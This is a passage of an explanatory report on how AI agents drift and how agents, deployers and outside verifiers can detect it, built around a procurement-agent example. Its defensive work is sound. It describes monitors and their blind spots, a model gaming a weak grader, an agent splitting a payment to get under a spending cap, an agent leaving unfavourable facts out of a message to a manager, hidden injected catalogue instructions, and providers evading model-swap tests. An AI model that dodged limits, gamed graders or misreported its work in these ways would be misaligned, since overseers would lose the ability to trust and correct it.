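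The two 2026 studies are compatible. Vaugrante and colleagues produced a large change in a broad trait, and self-ratings reflected it. A rise from 1% to 3% in one purchasing habit is a much smaller and narrower change, closer to what Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict. Kang and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since their agents' stated commitments scored well even before the agents broke the rules.

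### Detecting a disturbance inside the model

An agent might do better if it could detect a change in its own processing directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this ability in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, when a prompt mentioned a word such as "dust". Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that represented the word. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

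Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Some failures were obvious, as when the model, with "ocean" injected, denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. None of the production models tested gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection.

The prompt had told the model that researchers might inject thoughts. When Lindsey left out this explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested real detection. A working agent gets no such explanation either, since nobody tells it when to expect a change.

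Other researchers have reproduced the effect in open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did so with Qwen-32B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found moderate detection with no false alarms, and traced the ability to a late stage of training in which models learn from pairs of better and worse answers. That training may also hide some of the ability. Disabling the part of Gemma3-27B's processing that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

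Researchers dispute what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found the results highly sensitive to the prompt, and argues that models can register an anomaly without knowing what it is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that they may react to an irregularity and report it without representing their own state. A drift alarm could work under either explanation. The bigger problem is that an injected pattern clashes with everything else the model is processing, whereas a replaced model or a shortened prompt becomes the new baseline.

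### Training an agent to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession, which is a report on its own answer. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for the confession. The model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any doubtful judgement calls. During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting a fault.

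In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, not just of those with violations. If the model misbehaved in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. The figure also doesn't show how much the training to confess achieved, because a model without that training might admit to many violations when asked.

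In a second, more telling experiment, OpenAI used a weak, easily fooled model to grade and reward both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit this grader in its answers, which scored better while a stronger evaluator found them less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, until it admitted nearly every failure. In one example, a model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with those counts to impress the grader, then confessed that the counts were wrong.

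Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. This matters for drift because in a confession the model compares its answer with its current instructions. If an engineer has deleted the sentence about second quotes, even an honest agent will find that it followed every remaining instruction and will have nothing to confess.

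*Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that models trained to admit simple errors also became more willing to disclose hidden objectives. But the researchers put those objectives in the prompt, and they caution that the result may not hold for objectives a model acquires in training.

### When the instructions disappear

An agent can also lose instructions that are still intact on disk. In February 2026 a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began referring to Paul as someone else. It also told its user that it couldn't message them on Discord, the chat service they were talking on. This happened after a run of "heartbeats", scheduled messages that prompt an agent to check whether anything needs doing.

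*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces the loss of Paul's persona to the harness, the software that runs the model and assembles its prompts. The harness supplied the persona when a session began but not when the session resumed. In a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the 21 messages of conversation remained. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats caused the loss, but could not reproduce the failure in 46 attempts that kept the persona in the system prompt, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

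A comparison with signed files would have passed, because nobody had edited a file. An instruction to run the comparison would also have disappeared with the rest of the persona.

Fraile Navarro then ran 40 sessions with this fault and 20 in which the harness supplied the persona on every turn. Each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a human message. The agent failed in 37 of the 40 faulty sessions and in none of the other 20. It failed by treating Paul as someone else, not recognising the chat channel or leaking the heartbeat's code word into its reply. One heartbeat was enough to cause these failures, and adding more didn't raise the failure rate.

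Losing the persona didn't always lead to a visible failure. In 20 sessions where a conversation with many references to Paul came just before the loss, the agent never treated Paul as another person. Fraile Navarro also tried restoring the persona to the system prompt in ten sessions, and the agent took on the Paul persona again in all of them.

A contradiction from the user ("I'm reading you on Discord, mate") restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 failed sessions, but the recovery was mostly superficial. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona. The other recovered agents answered as Claude, the model's default identity. Fraile Navarro settled on this way of sorting the answers after coders disagreed about the original categories, which showed a similar gap (0 of 18 compared with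 15 of 17).

In another test, the human message didn't mention Paul by name. All ten agents replied appropriately but identified themselves as Claude when asked. A direct question could therefore reveal a change that didn't show in ordinary conversation, but someone had to ask it and know that the right answer was Paul.

The harness could also have hidden some of the failed replies from the user. It removed the heartbeat's code word from replies and dropped any reply that was then empty. By Fraile Navarro's count, it would have dropped 9 of the 37 failed replies.

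The study covers one model family and one harness, and it tests conversation rather than work such as purchasing. But a purchasing agent could lose a rule about second quotes in the same way if that rule were in the missing text. Another user independently reported the fault three months after the incident, and the harness's developers fixed it by supplying the persona on every turn by default.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

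An agent that can recite its instructions may still not follow them. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) introduces PAI-Bench, a benchmark that separates three abilities: recalling a fact about oneself, combining several facts into a self-description, and acting on a stated value in a new situation. It tests the third by asking the agent to choose between lawful, equally feasible actions that its declared values would rank differently. Some pairs of profiles get identical questions with opposite right answers, so an agent can't score well by giving a sensible default.

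Scoring happens outside the agent. Each agent receives its identity document through its normal start-up files and then answers ordinary messages. A separate process holds the expected answers, so the agent can't look them up or change its scores.

Zhao and Zhao tested three GPT-5.6 models on 16 invented profiles, each of which named a "parent", the earlier agent from which the profiled agent descended. The agents named the parent in all 48 cases when asked for it directly, but in only one of 48 when asked to describe who they were and where they came from. In a follow-up with eight profiles, the number of descriptions that included all three identifying names rose from none to seven when the request listed the fields to include. The agents had the facts, but whether they reported them depended on how the question was worded.

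On one set of profiles, the model called Terra scored 71% for recall and 57% for behaviour, while Sol scored 78% and 80%. A good recall score is therefore poor evidence that an agent will act on what it recalls. Even if the procurement agent recites its second-quote rule correctly every morning, the company still has to check the orders to see whether the agent followed it.

Moving the scoring outside the agent doesn't make it accurate. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 graded the same answers, they gave identical marks less than half the time, and Claude's average was 12.5 percentage points lower. The benchmark also compares separate agents rather than following one over time, so its method could be used to test for drift, but its results don't measure it.

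### When the judge changes with the behaviour

The main objection to self-monitoring is that whatever changed the agent's behaviour may also have changed the judgement it uses to check that behaviour. Suppose the procurement agent admits to half of its skipped quotes and wrongly reports a skip on one in 1,000 proper orders. At the old skip rate of 1%, it reports about six skips a week. At 3% it reports about 16, and a company that counts these reports will see the rise. But if whatever raised the skip rate also cuts the share of skips the agent admits to from a half to a sixth, it will still report about six a week, and the company will miss the increase.

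In one experiment, Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into a model's reply as if the model had written it. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended, so changing its internal state had changed its judgement of its own output.

An agent without lasting memory also has no baseline of its own. It can tell whether today's orders meet today's instructions, but not whether it behaved differently in March. Giving it a memory helps only if the memory is sound. Notes that gradually lead it to favour one supplier are themselves a cause of drift, and an agent that writes its own baseline can rewrite it. A dependable baseline is a signed record held by someone else, so self-monitoring requires another party.

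Part of this objection can be answered. An agent's judgement doesn't always worsen with its behaviour. The confessions of OpenAI's model improved while its answers got worse, and Vaugrante and colleagues' models rated themselves as more harmful after the bad training. The agent also has its full context at every step, including tool errors and retrieved text that an outsider may never see. It can run its checks on every order, since comparing files takes almost no computation and a review in a fresh conversation takes one more call to the model.

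An admission is also much more informative than silence. In the example above, 3% of orders lack a second quote and the agent admits to half of them. If the agent admits to skipping the quote on an order, there is a 94% chance that it did. If it stays silent, the chance is still 1.5%, down from 3%. A company should therefore investigate admissions promptly and treat silence as only weak evidence that the agent got the quote. For the same reason, admissions can supplement the controller's own reading of the agent's reasoning, even if they can't replace it.

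### Which causes an agent can catch

None of these studies put one agent through all five causes of change, so the following assessments are inferences from the separate results.

| Cause | Can the agent catch it? |
|---|---|
| Changed tools or data | Often, if the fault is visible. A timeout appears in the agent's context, but a plausible wrong price does not look like a fault. |
| An edited configuration | Yes, if the agent compares its files with a signed copy and the edit leaves that check in place. It will miss text that the harness fails to load. |
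| Accumulated context or memory | Sometimes. The rule is still in the instructions, so a review of recent orders in a fresh conversation, without the accumulated notes, can find violations. |
| Instructions injected by an outsider | Sometimes. The text is in the agent's context, but a model that has obeyed it may also approve the result. |
| A replaced model | Rarely. The files match, and the new model has no record of how the old one behaved. |

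Drift is hardest for an agent to notice when its model has been replaced, because the new model both places the orders and checks them. The agent could compare the model's version label with the approved one, but that fails if the provider serves a new model under the old name. If the agent reviewed its orders against the written rule, it would find that it skips some quotes, but not that the previous model skipped fewer.

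## What can the controller see, and what does it miss?

When a new model replaces the old one, the procurement agent can't tell that it now skips second quotes more often, but the company that controls it can compare this week's records with March's if it kept them. The controller also knows what it approved and can stop the agent. In principle, this makes it the best placed of the four parties, but several organisations may share the controller's role, each with only some of the information, and many don't keep the records needed for this comparison.

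### Logs and the task behind them

A complete action log lists, for each order, the task the agent received, the model version and configuration hash, every tool call with its result, the text the agent retrieved, its use of memory and the purchase. A short program can use such a log to count the skipped quotes, and CUSUM can detect the rise in about five days.

This works only if somebody has told the program to look for second quotes. Security teams usually look for unusual actions. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Paul Reid of the security firm AttackIQ advises them to start with the tools and data that agents normally use. That would catch a procurement agent that opened the payroll files. But the drifting agent uses no new tools or data and only calls a familiar service less often.

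Some changes leave every log entry looking proper. Forrester describes an agent that gets round a $1,000 cap on single transactions by splitting a $5,000 payment into five. It also describes an agent that asks a procurement manager to approve a supplier, giving three points in the supplier's favour but leaving out pending litigation and a failed quality audit. The log would show only that a manager approved the choice. A program could catch the split payment by adding up the payments on each invoice. A reviewer would have to compare the agent's message with the supplier's file to catch the omission.

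Interpreting the log also requires knowing the agent's task. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* points out that a log can record that an agent opened a file, while the assignment helps explain whether it had a reason to. If the procurement agent skips a quote for a part that only one firm makes, the deployer can recognise the reason and approve an exception, but an outsider with the same log would see a broken rule.

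Logs are often incomplete. According to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (passwords for software), which can make it impossible to tell which agent made a given call. Companies may also not be free to record everything. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security firm Trellix, described in Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, at 46%.

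### Rerunning the same tests

A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks that a controller reruns after each update to check whether anything has got worse. For the procurement agent, it might be 100 practice orders given to a copy of the agent that cannot spend money.

If the practice orders resemble ordinary ones, 100 are too few to detect a small change reliably. If the company set an alarm at four skipped quotes, an agent with an unchanged 1% skip rate would trigger it in about 2% of test runs, but an agent whose rate had risen to 3% would trigger it in only 35%. With 1,000 practice orders and an alarm at 18 skips, the company would catch that rise about 99% of the time.

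Testing with harder orders costs less. Suppose the company writes 100 orders with tight deadlines and impatient managers, and the old model skips the second quote on 10% of them while the new one skips it on 30%. An alarm set to go off at 18 skips would catch the change more than 99% of the time, with false alarms in about 1% of runs. But such a suite measures only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

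To decide what to include, Scale AI, which tests other companies' agents before launch, starts with a written list of harms, according to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. The list usually covers about 15 kinds of harm, with examples of safe, bad and borderline output for each. A company could write a similar list for its purchasing rules, including borderline cases such as a supplier that quotes by telephone.

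A test suite can reveal drift only if its set-up includes the cause. A copy of the agent with an empty memory won't show drift that comes from months of notes, and a simulated quotation service that never times out won't show how the agent behaves when the real one does. A controller can vary the set-up to find the cause. If the agent skips quotes with its current memory but not with an empty one, the notes are the likely cause. A controller that owns the parts can swap the model, instructions and tools in the same way, which the agent can't do for itself and an outsider can rarely do.

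### Having another model read the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls and results. A controller can give the transcript and the company's rules to another model and ask it to find violations. This suits behaviour that a simple program can't count, such as leaving unfavourable facts out of a message to a manager.

Model providers monitor agents' behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, states that the company monitors all tool-using runs in Astra's external deployment for misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

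If the procurement agent ran on Astra, OpenAI's monitor would cover its runs too, but a missing second quote on a routine order would probably not count as misalignment. The coding comparison wouldn't help the company much, because a model can improve across 54,000 coding tasks and still get worse at obtaining second quotes. The company would therefore need its own reviewer applying its own rules.

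### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A controller that can read this text may learn why a quote is missing. For example, the agent might have written that the quotation service timed out, or that no further quotes were needed according to the catalogue. The provider has the full text, but deployers often get only a summary or nothing.

This advantage has shrunk. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. The document published with the model, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The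 decline makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence that an agent has behaved well, but it doesn't show that agents built on Astra behave worse.

The decline also makes comparisons over time less reliable. If a company counted suspicious passages in its agent's reasoning and then moved from Sol to Astra, the count could fall even if the agent skipped as many quotes as before. Action logs don't have this problem, because a quote request the agent never sent will be missing from the log whatever the model writes in its reasoning. For the procurement agent, less readable reasoning would make the cause of the drift harder to find, but the log would still show the rise in skipped quotes. Losing readable reasoning matters more when the behaviour has few outward signs.

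Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before writing anything. They worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until humans couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning monitorable.

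### Provider, deployer and user

The model provider knows when it changed the model and has tested the new one. It also receives the agent's prompts, which may include the rule about second quotes. But it doesn't know how much the company cares about that rule or which exceptions the company has approved.

The deployer knows the agent's purpose and can see every order, but may not know that the model has changed. Being told when it changed would help the deployer a lot, because it could then compare the 1,000 orders before the change with the 1,000 after, instead of searching for a change that might have come at any time.

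The user sees only results. A factory manager who asked for 500 valves sees the valves and the price, but not that the agent failed to request a quote. Users can still sometimes detect drift because they know what they asked for. In one of Forrester's examples, a user wants the cheapest cloud host that meets the rules, and the agent recommends one that costs 40% more because it is faster to set up. Every step is within the agent's permissions, but the user can see that the recommendation doesn't match the request.

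Version pinning is the deployer's main protection against a silent change of model. Providers commonly offer a general model name, which always points to the current version, and dated names, which should keep pointing to the same version. A deployer that pins its agent to a dated name can run its regression suite on the next version before switching, and record who approved the switch.

Pinning has limits even for the model itself. Providers retire old versions, so the company must eventually switch to a newer one. A provider can also alter the agent's answers without touching the model's weights, by changing the software that serves the model or the filters around it. The company also has to trust that the provider is running the model it names. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, a developer's description of a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches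 it.

Pinning doesn't address the other four causes of drift. The quotation service or another of the agent's tools may also run on its own model, which the company hasn't pinned and may not know about.

A company that buys its agent from a vendor can't do most of this. The vendor chooses the model and writes the instructions, so the model's provider could announce a new version to the vendor without the company hearing of it. Forrester says such a company has a statement of what the agent can do and claims about its behaviour, but no evidence of how the agent produces that behaviour. Some security products score an agent's drift during a run and can stop it midway, but they need access to the agent's steps, which may not be available for a bought agent.

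Even so, the company may be able to count skipped quotes. If the agent requests quotes through the company's own accounts, the company has the same record it would have for an agent it had built. If the vendor also runs the quotation service, the company sees only orders and invoices, so it can't count the skips. A buyer should therefore ask where the records will be kept as well as what the agent can do. Forrester suggests that agent platforms may start to restrict agents that don't expose their plans for checking, which would give vendors a reason to make those plans available.

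### How much monitoring happens

The available figures come mostly from companies that sell monitoring or security products, so they have an interest in finding gaps.

Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour-based security, reported in November 2026 that 46% of the security professionals it surveyed called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* gives the figure as 43.6% and the sample as 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, so few chose an answer in between. Nobody checked these self-ratings. Answers to a more concrete question in the survey were similar, with roughly half of respondents saying they kept behavioural baselines for agents, compared with 76.2%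 for user sign-ins.

The 82% and 47.1% figures quoted earlier come from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Claw Times reports that 82% of executives believed their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions, but this doesn't measure whether they could detect a change in an agent's behaviour. According to *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, a developer's blog post, an average of 47.1% of an organisation's agents are "actively monitored or secured". An agent with tightly restricted access might count as secured even if nobody watched what it did.

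Accounts of that survey also conflict. Gravitee's February release (2026) reported that 47% of agents were *not* monitored, whereas an article on longform.social puts that share at 53%, which fits the monitored share of 47.1%. Gravitee describes the sample as 750 technology chiefs, and IT Brief UK adds that 500 were in the US and 250 in the UK, at firms with more than 250 employees. Claw Times instead gives 919 executives and practitioners. In all these versions, the monitored share is about half.

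Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports on a later wave with clearer methods, a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK in October. They said 57% of their agents were monitored and secured, compared with 56% in April. But only one in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier, and only 6% could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Being unable to reconstruct past actions makes slow drift especially hard to detect. If the procurement agent's notes lead it astray over several months, a company that can't reconstruct the agent's actions from last month can't compare them with this month's.

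A company's confidence that it can see its AI agents is a poor guide to whether it can. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into AI agents, but 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them were highly confident and had also discovered unknown agents. If nobody has listed an agent, the company has no baseline for detecting drift in its behaviour.

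More encouragingly, Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that only seven of 202 technology and security leaders said they most often first learned of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. However, respondents could count only behaviour they knew about, so the survey doesn't show how much drift went unnoticed.

### Alerts, variety and reasons to look away

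Even a controller with good records may have more alerts than it can read. The reviewing model described earlier catches 90% of skipped quotes and wrongly flags 2% of proper orders. At the old skip rate, it would raise about 29 flags a week, about 20 of them false. In Gravitee's October survey, 16% of organisations ran more than 150 agents. With 150 agents as busy as the one reviewed here, the model would raise about 4,300 flags a week. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 18 people working full time.

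The controller can fix this by monitoring the rate of flags instead of reading each one. A CUSUM on the flag rate would detect the rise from 1% to 3% in about two weeks. At the threshold used earlier, 150 of these monitors would give fewer than ten false alarms a year in total. Staff would then read flagged orders only after an alarm, or when a single flag is serious enough to need attention by itself. Monitoring the rate doesn't help with an agent that handles only a few orders a month.

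Legitimate variation in the agent's work is a subtler problem. Suppose the agent skips 0.5% of second quotes on ordinary orders and 5.5% on urgent ones. In a normal week with 900 ordinary and 100 urgent orders, it skips about ten. If a storm damages a factory and half of the week's 1,000 orders are urgent, it skips about 30. The overall rate rises from 1% to 3%, as in the original example, although the agent treats each kind of order as it always did.

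A deployer that records the task can avoid this false alarm by scoring each order against the usual rate for that kind of task. It can still combine all the scores in a single CUSUM, so it detects drift almost as quickly. But it has to know which differences between tasks matter, and new kinds of task have no baseline. In an Abnormal AI survey reported by Help Net Security, respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines.

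The controller's own interests are a harder problem, because better statistics won't change them. Skipping second quotes makes purchasing faster, and a manager whose bonus depends on speed has little reason to call it drift. Monitoring also reduces the savings that justified the agent. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by the security firm Rubrik, in which over 80% said that agents required more work in manual oversight than they saved.

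However, a deployer usually pays for its agent's mistakes, in this case through higher prices, and companies do stop agents when the harm is obvious. In Gravitee's October survey, 58% had revoked an agent's access during a live incident, though 17% changed nothing afterwards. Companies need more resolve to act on drift when there is no obvious incident.

A company can reduce the conflict by setting the threshold and the response before any alarm occurs, and by sending alarms to finance or internal audit as well as to purchasing. It is less clear who should define normal behaviour. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that whoever is responsible for an agent should set its baseline. That person knows the work best, but may also gain most from a generous definition of normal. They could propose the baseline and somebody outside the team could approve it.

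### Which causes a controller can catch

The table assumes that the deployer built its own agent and keeps complete logs. Its entries are inferences from how the tools work, as with the agent's own checks, because no study has tested one controller against all five causes.

| Cause | Deployer | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| A replaced model | Yes, through scheduled tests or logs, even without notice. | It knows about the change but not the effect on second quotes. |
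| An edited configuration | Yes. The hash shows the edit, and tests show what it did. | Rarely. It sees different prompts but not whether anyone approved them. |
| Accumulated context or memory | Yes, if its logs go back far enough. Tests with an empty memory will miss it. | Rarely. |
| Changed tools or data | Often. Timeouts appear in the log, but a plausible wrong price needs a second source. | Rarely. |
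| Instructions injected by an outsider | Often, if the log keeps retrieved text and someone or something reviews it. | Sometimes, if its monitor recognises the attack. |

A deployer that bought its agent can see less on every row of the table, especially for edited configurations, where it may have neither the files nor the hash. Even a deployer with complete logs may miss injected instructions, because a line hidden in a catalogue may affect only one large order. One skipped quote would not trigger CUSUM, so the company would have to review that order's transcript to catch it.

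## What can a third-party verifier establish?

Unlike a purchasing manager, an outside verifier usually gains nothing from skipped quotes, and it can keep its own copy of the baseline where whatever changed the agent can't reach it. But it doesn't run the agent, so it can establish only as much as its access allows. Outside verification covers four different kinds of check.

| Kind of check | What the verifier sees | How often | Who grants access |
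|---|---|---|---|
| One-off audit | One version of the system, its documents and its answers to the auditor's tests | Once, or at each major release | The company under audit |
| Repeated tests through the public interface | Replies to the verifier's own prompts | As often as the verifier can afford, even hourly | Nobody, beyond an ordinary customer account, though the provider can limit it |
| Runtime review of an agent's history | The agent's messages, tool calls and results | Whenever somebody wants a certificate | The deployer or the user |
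| Evaluators working inside the company | Internal systems, staff and training, with exceptions | Continuously, while the arrangement lasts | The developer |

A verifier needs at least two audits, done at different times, to detect drift, though a single audit can find faults. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes voluntary agreements from August 2024 that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, so it could audit a model more than once. But an audit of a model does not cover the procurement agent's instructions, memory and tools, where most of the five causes of change arise.

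### Testing for a changed model

The model behind the procurement agent may run on another firm's servers, where a verifier can't inspect it. The verifier can still send it prompts and compare the replies with earlier ones:

1. Fix a set of prompts and settings, such as the length of the replies and how random they are.
2. Send each prompt several times and store the replies as the reference.
3. Later, send the same prompts again with the same settings.
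4. Measure how far the two sets of replies differ.
5. Pool all the replies, deal them at random into two new sets, and repeat this many times. If fewer than, say, 5% of the deals produce a difference as large as the real one, conclude that the model has changed.

Suppose the verifier asks the agent the same purchasing question ten times in March, and nine replies recommend getting a second quote. In April, only three of ten do. Splitting the 20 replies at random into two groups of ten would produce a difference of six or more in the number recommending a second quote only about 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the change.

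Real replies are free text, so the fourth step needs a distance between sets of texts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, lined up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counted the positions where both had the same token (a word or part of a word). Their distance is

$$\bar{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}}$$

where each $\bar{k}$ is the average number of matches between two replies from the sets named. If the model hasn't changed, a reply from March resembles one from April as closely as it resembles another from March, and the distance is near zero.

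With 25 prompts, an average of ten replies to each, and false alarms held to 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compression of the model to save money and watermarking of its text. It did much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Swaps between unrelated models were easy to detect, but when Llama-3.1 8B replaced the nearly nine times larger Llama-3.1 70B, the test missed the swap about a quarter of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven didn't match the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

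To find out when a model changed, a verifier has to keep repeating the test, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used a far stricter rule. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded the probabilities the model gave its most likely tokens. They flagged a change only if the shift in those probabilities was at least 12 standard deviations above the usual level for that endpoint.

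Hourly checks on 189 endpoints over more than four months detected 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, so the number of false alarms is unknown. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and it has trouble detecting a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which changes the model very little. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities the method needs.

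*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without the probabilities. When randomness is set to its minimum, a model usually starts its reply to a given prompt with the same word every time. For some prompts, however, two words are tied for most likely, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the words still appears. The verifier sends five such prompts three times each. If the ties are even, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same word all three times on any one prompt, but only about a one in a thousand chance of doing so on all five.

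On nine small open-weight models, this method scored a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method did so 61% of the time at the same cost. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. A public changelog corroborated one, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. The search found no tied prompts on roughly a quarter of endpoints, and two couldn't be tested because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first word.

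### Resellers, and providers that recognise a test

Some companies buy access to a model through a reseller, and the reseller can save money by secretly serving a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers and found that 11 failed to match the advertised model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reseller that passes the test can still switch models the following week.

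Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, detect such substitutions by asking questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which are obscure enough that models disagree but familiar enough that the genuine model gives the same answer nearly every time. Even a wrong answer is useful if the genuine model gives it consistently. The verifier counts the answers that differ from the genuine model's stored answers and tests whether there are more than that model's own inconsistency would explain.

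The test detected all 155 substitutions among 16 commercial models. It raised no false alarms when the researchers compared each model with itself, or in another 30 comparisons under varied settings. With only 46 such trials, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6% is still plausible. In simulations where the reseller substituted the model on only 15% of requests, an extended version of the test detected the substitution 95% of the time. In the field, 7 of 28 endpoints failed the test. Fang and colleagues left out swaps to a model in a higher price tier because a reseller has little reason to make them, but such an upgrade could still change how the procurement agent treats second quotes.

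Tests through a public interface work best when the provider treats the verifier like any other customer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could evade them. It could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or use a cheaper model for a fraction of all requests. When a compressed copy supplied a fifth of the replies, the test from Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style couldn't tell compressed copies from originals.

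Later methods try to make the verifier's queries harder for the provider to recognise. Fang and colleagues generate fresh, ordinary-looking questions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one reply to each prompt, which it ranks among many replies from a trusted copy of the model, so it works only on models with public weights. Chauvin's two methods send the same few prompts repeatedly, so a provider that wanted to evade them could learn to recognise those prompts.

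All these tests examine the model, not the agent, so they are of limited use for detecting drift even when the provider is honest. A single step of further training can trigger the tied-word test without changing the agent's purchasing. Fang and colleagues designed their test to ignore differences in the system prompt, so it would not detect the change if an engineer deleted the rule about second quotes. An alarm is most useful as a signal for the company to rerun its practice orders and compare the orders from before the alarm with those from after it.

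### Certifying an agent's history

A verifier can assess behaviour more directly by reading a record of what the agent has done. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, carry an identifier with attached information such as past incidents or safety certificates. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user is about to exchange sensitive information with somebody else's agent and worries that an outsider has hijacked it. A trusted third party checks the agent's interaction history for injected instructions while the agent is running. If it finds none, it adds a certificate to the agent's ID and the user goes ahead with the exchange.

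The supplier marketplace could ask for such a certificate before accepting an order. An auditor reading the procurement agent's history might well find the hidden catalogue line that discourages further quotes. But the certificate covers the history only up to the moment of the check. If the agent opens the catalogue a minute later, it will place its next order under a clean certificate, so certificates would need to carry a timestamp and expire quickly.

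A search for injected instructions also wouldn't reveal a gradual rise in skipped quotes, since no single history shows the rise. An auditor that certified every order could count the skips and would detect the rise as soon as the company would, but one that sampled only a few orders would take far longer.

Chan and colleagues concede that the third party would see the agent's whole interaction history. For a purchasing agent, that could include suppliers' confidential prices and the most the company is willing to pay. They suggest research into audits that preserve privacy. Alternatively, the auditor could test the agent's behaviour at runtime and link the results to its ID. This would keep the history private, but the auditor would have no evidence of what the agent did in real work. Chan and colleagues also warn that time stamps and other details in incident reports could help outsiders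 identify the user.

Chan and colleagues propose a design but report no experiment on how many injections such a review would catch. They also name the deployer as a possible certifier. That might suit a user who only wants to know that an outsider hasn't taken over the agent, but the certifier would not be independent when the deployer benefits from the drift.

### Why a tested agent may behave differently

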